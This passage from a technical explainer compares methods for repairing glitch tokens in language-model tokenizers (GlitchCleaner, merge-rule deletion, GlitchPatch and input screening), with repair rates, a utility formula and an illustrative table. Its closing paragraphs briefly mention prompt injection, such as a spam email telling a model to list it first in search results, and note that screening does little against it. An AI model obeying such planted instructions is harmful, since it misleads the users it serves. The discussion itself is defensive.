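Fan and colleagues trained the module on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers. It repaired an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens across five models, ranging from 69.38% for Gemma-2b-it to 94.80% for Mistral-7B. The paper describes no separate test set of tokens or prompts, so some of these repairs may be memorised answers to one particular question. Training on the tokens that need repair is reasonable because the list is fixed, but users will put those tokens in many other kinds of sentence.

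An open gate also affects the rest of the prompt. Gemma-2b-it's mathematics score fell from 10.99 to 9.33 while its MMLU score rose from 38.14 to 40.27, presumably because many test questions contained one of the 29,831 tokens listed for that model. Both scores hardly changed on average across the five models. Llama 2 ran about 5% slower.

### Why deleting merge rules fails

All three repairs require changes inside the model, which a company may want to avoid once it has tested and deployed the model. A simpler idea is to delete the merge rule that produces the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller, familiar pieces.

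Tang and colleagues tested going one step back in the merges on Llama-3.1-8B. This repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens, or about 8,100, but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, or about 10,300, so the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

The damage occurs because longer tokens depend on the same merges. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without it, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails on a word it used to handle. Picky BPE avoids this problem because the model trains on the new splits from the start.

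Going further back in the merges broke even more normal tokens, and no depth was best for both models. Llama's repair rate fell to 33.14% at two steps and rose to 37.84% at three, while Qwen's was highest at two.

### How GlitchPatch works

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues developed after GlitchEdit, keeps all the merge rules. After the tokenizer has finished, GlitchPatch replaces only the remaining glitch tokens with smaller pieces. In their example, the model was asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, and described a game about building forts. When the question said "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. GlitchPatch gives the model the pieces without adding the space.

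It prepares a table of replacements in advance, searching separately for each glitch token:

1. It finds ways to spell the token with normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary.
2. It gives each spelling a rough score, based on how often its pieces and neighbouring pairs fail a few extra tests, and keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of these into full prompts and rejects any that fails a repetition, spelling or length test.
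4. It runs 12 more prompts and calculates a utility for each remaining spelling. The highest one goes forward if it exceeds 0.05.
5. It tests that spelling on four new prompts and adds it to the table only if all four succeed.

The utility is the share of prompts that the replacement fixes, minus a penalty for prompts that it breaks and a small charge for extra tokens:

U = N_fix / m − κ N_reg / m₊ − λ Δ / B

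Here m is the number of prompts (12), and m₊ is how many of them the original token passed. N_fix and N_reg are the numbers of prompts fixed and broken, Δ is the number of extra tokens, and B is the maximum allowed (8). The weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02.

Suppose that "rastructure" originally passes four of the 12 prompts. The splits and counts below are invented.

| Replacement | Fixed | Broken | Extra tokens | Utility |
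|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra · structure | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.50 |
| rast · ruct · ure | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.16 |

GlitchPatch selects the first split, although it fixes fewer prompts, because the second breaks one that used to work. If the first split then passes the last four tests, GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" with "ra" and "structure" wherever the fragment stands alone. "Infrastructure" stays a single token because the tokenizer can still use "rastructure" as an intermediate step in building it. The model can also copy the fragment by writing "ra" and then "structure" instead of producing the glitch token.

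GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.50% for Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% for Llama-3.1-70B. In three of the models, skipping the search and always splitting a glitch token into the two parts that formed it repaired only 38% to 44%.

No normal token got worse, but the design guarantees this because the table contains only glitch tokens, so a normal token tested alone reaches the model unchanged. A longer text that contains a replaced token can still get a different answer. Of 31,640 benchmark answers, 489 involved a replacement, and of these, five changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

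GlitchPatch cannot repair about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. These have no usable alternative spelling, mostly because they are already very short. Its table also works for only one tokenizer and one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any further training. This took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

### Why repair rates are hard to compare

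The published average repair rates for GlitchCleaner (86.88%) and GlitchPatch (85.10%) are not directly comparable because they come from different models, tests and lists of glitch tokens. GlitchCleaner's average covers only repetition, although Fan and colleagues also repaired 94.43% of spelling failures and 92.45% of length failures in Llama 2. GlitchPatch's average counts a token as repaired only if it passes all three tasks.

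The choice of prompt also affects the repair rate. Fan and colleagues asked a clearer question and counted 1,682 fewer glitch tokens in Llama 2 than Zhang and colleagues did. If the smaller group lies entirely within the larger, rewording the question alone would count as repairing 26% of Zhang and colleagues' tokens. Even the comparison between GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber is indirect, because Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's percentages from the original paper and evidently multiplied them by their own token counts.

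Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models and scored them the same way. The normal tokens total about 1.58 million.

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired (any of three tasks) | Repaired among those that failed repetition | Normal tokens broken | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 22.9% | 382 | About 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 56.1% | 182 | None |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 68.3% | 713 | About 1% |
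| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 82.2% | 0 | Under 0.1% |

This is the best comparison available, but it probably favours GlitchPatch, because GlitchPatch's developers ran the test and the method selects replacements using other versions of the same three tasks. GlitchPatch also led on Tang and colleagues' three more realistic tasks, which were not used to select the replacements. Average accuracy on those tasks rose from 45.2% to 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and to 67.8% with GlitchPatch, which still left about a third of the answers wrong.

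### What an application builder can do

An ordinary chat API accepts text, not token numbers, so an application builder usually can't apply GlitchPatch to another company's model. The builder can still screen the input if the model's tokenizer is public, as cl100k_base is. The application would tokenize the complete prompt and compare the token numbers with a list of known glitch tokens, such as Fell's for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Searching the text for the strings is less reliable because one token's string can occur inside another's, as "useRal" does in "useRalativeImagePath".

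When the application finds a glitch token, it can reject the message or insert a space to make the tokenizer split the string. The builder should tokenize the changed text again, because the added space could produce another glitch token, such as " davidjl", which begins with a space.

A space does little harm in a question about "fort awesome", but it would break a file name, a password or a line of code. If the model only needs to pass the string along, the application can replace it with an ordinary placeholder and restore the original in the reply.

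Any list of glitch tokens used for screening will be incomplete, and it applies only to the model it was tested on. Many of the strings on Fell's list are names from real software, so screening can also block legitimate requests, such as a programmer's question about "CppGuid".

Screening does little against prompt injection in general. The spam email that tells a model to list it first in every search contains only ordinary words, so the filter finds nothing. Nearly all the successful attack texts in Tensor Trust also fell outside the artisanlib group. When an attack does contain a glitch token, splitting the token leaves the attacker's other instructions in place, and the model may still follow them.
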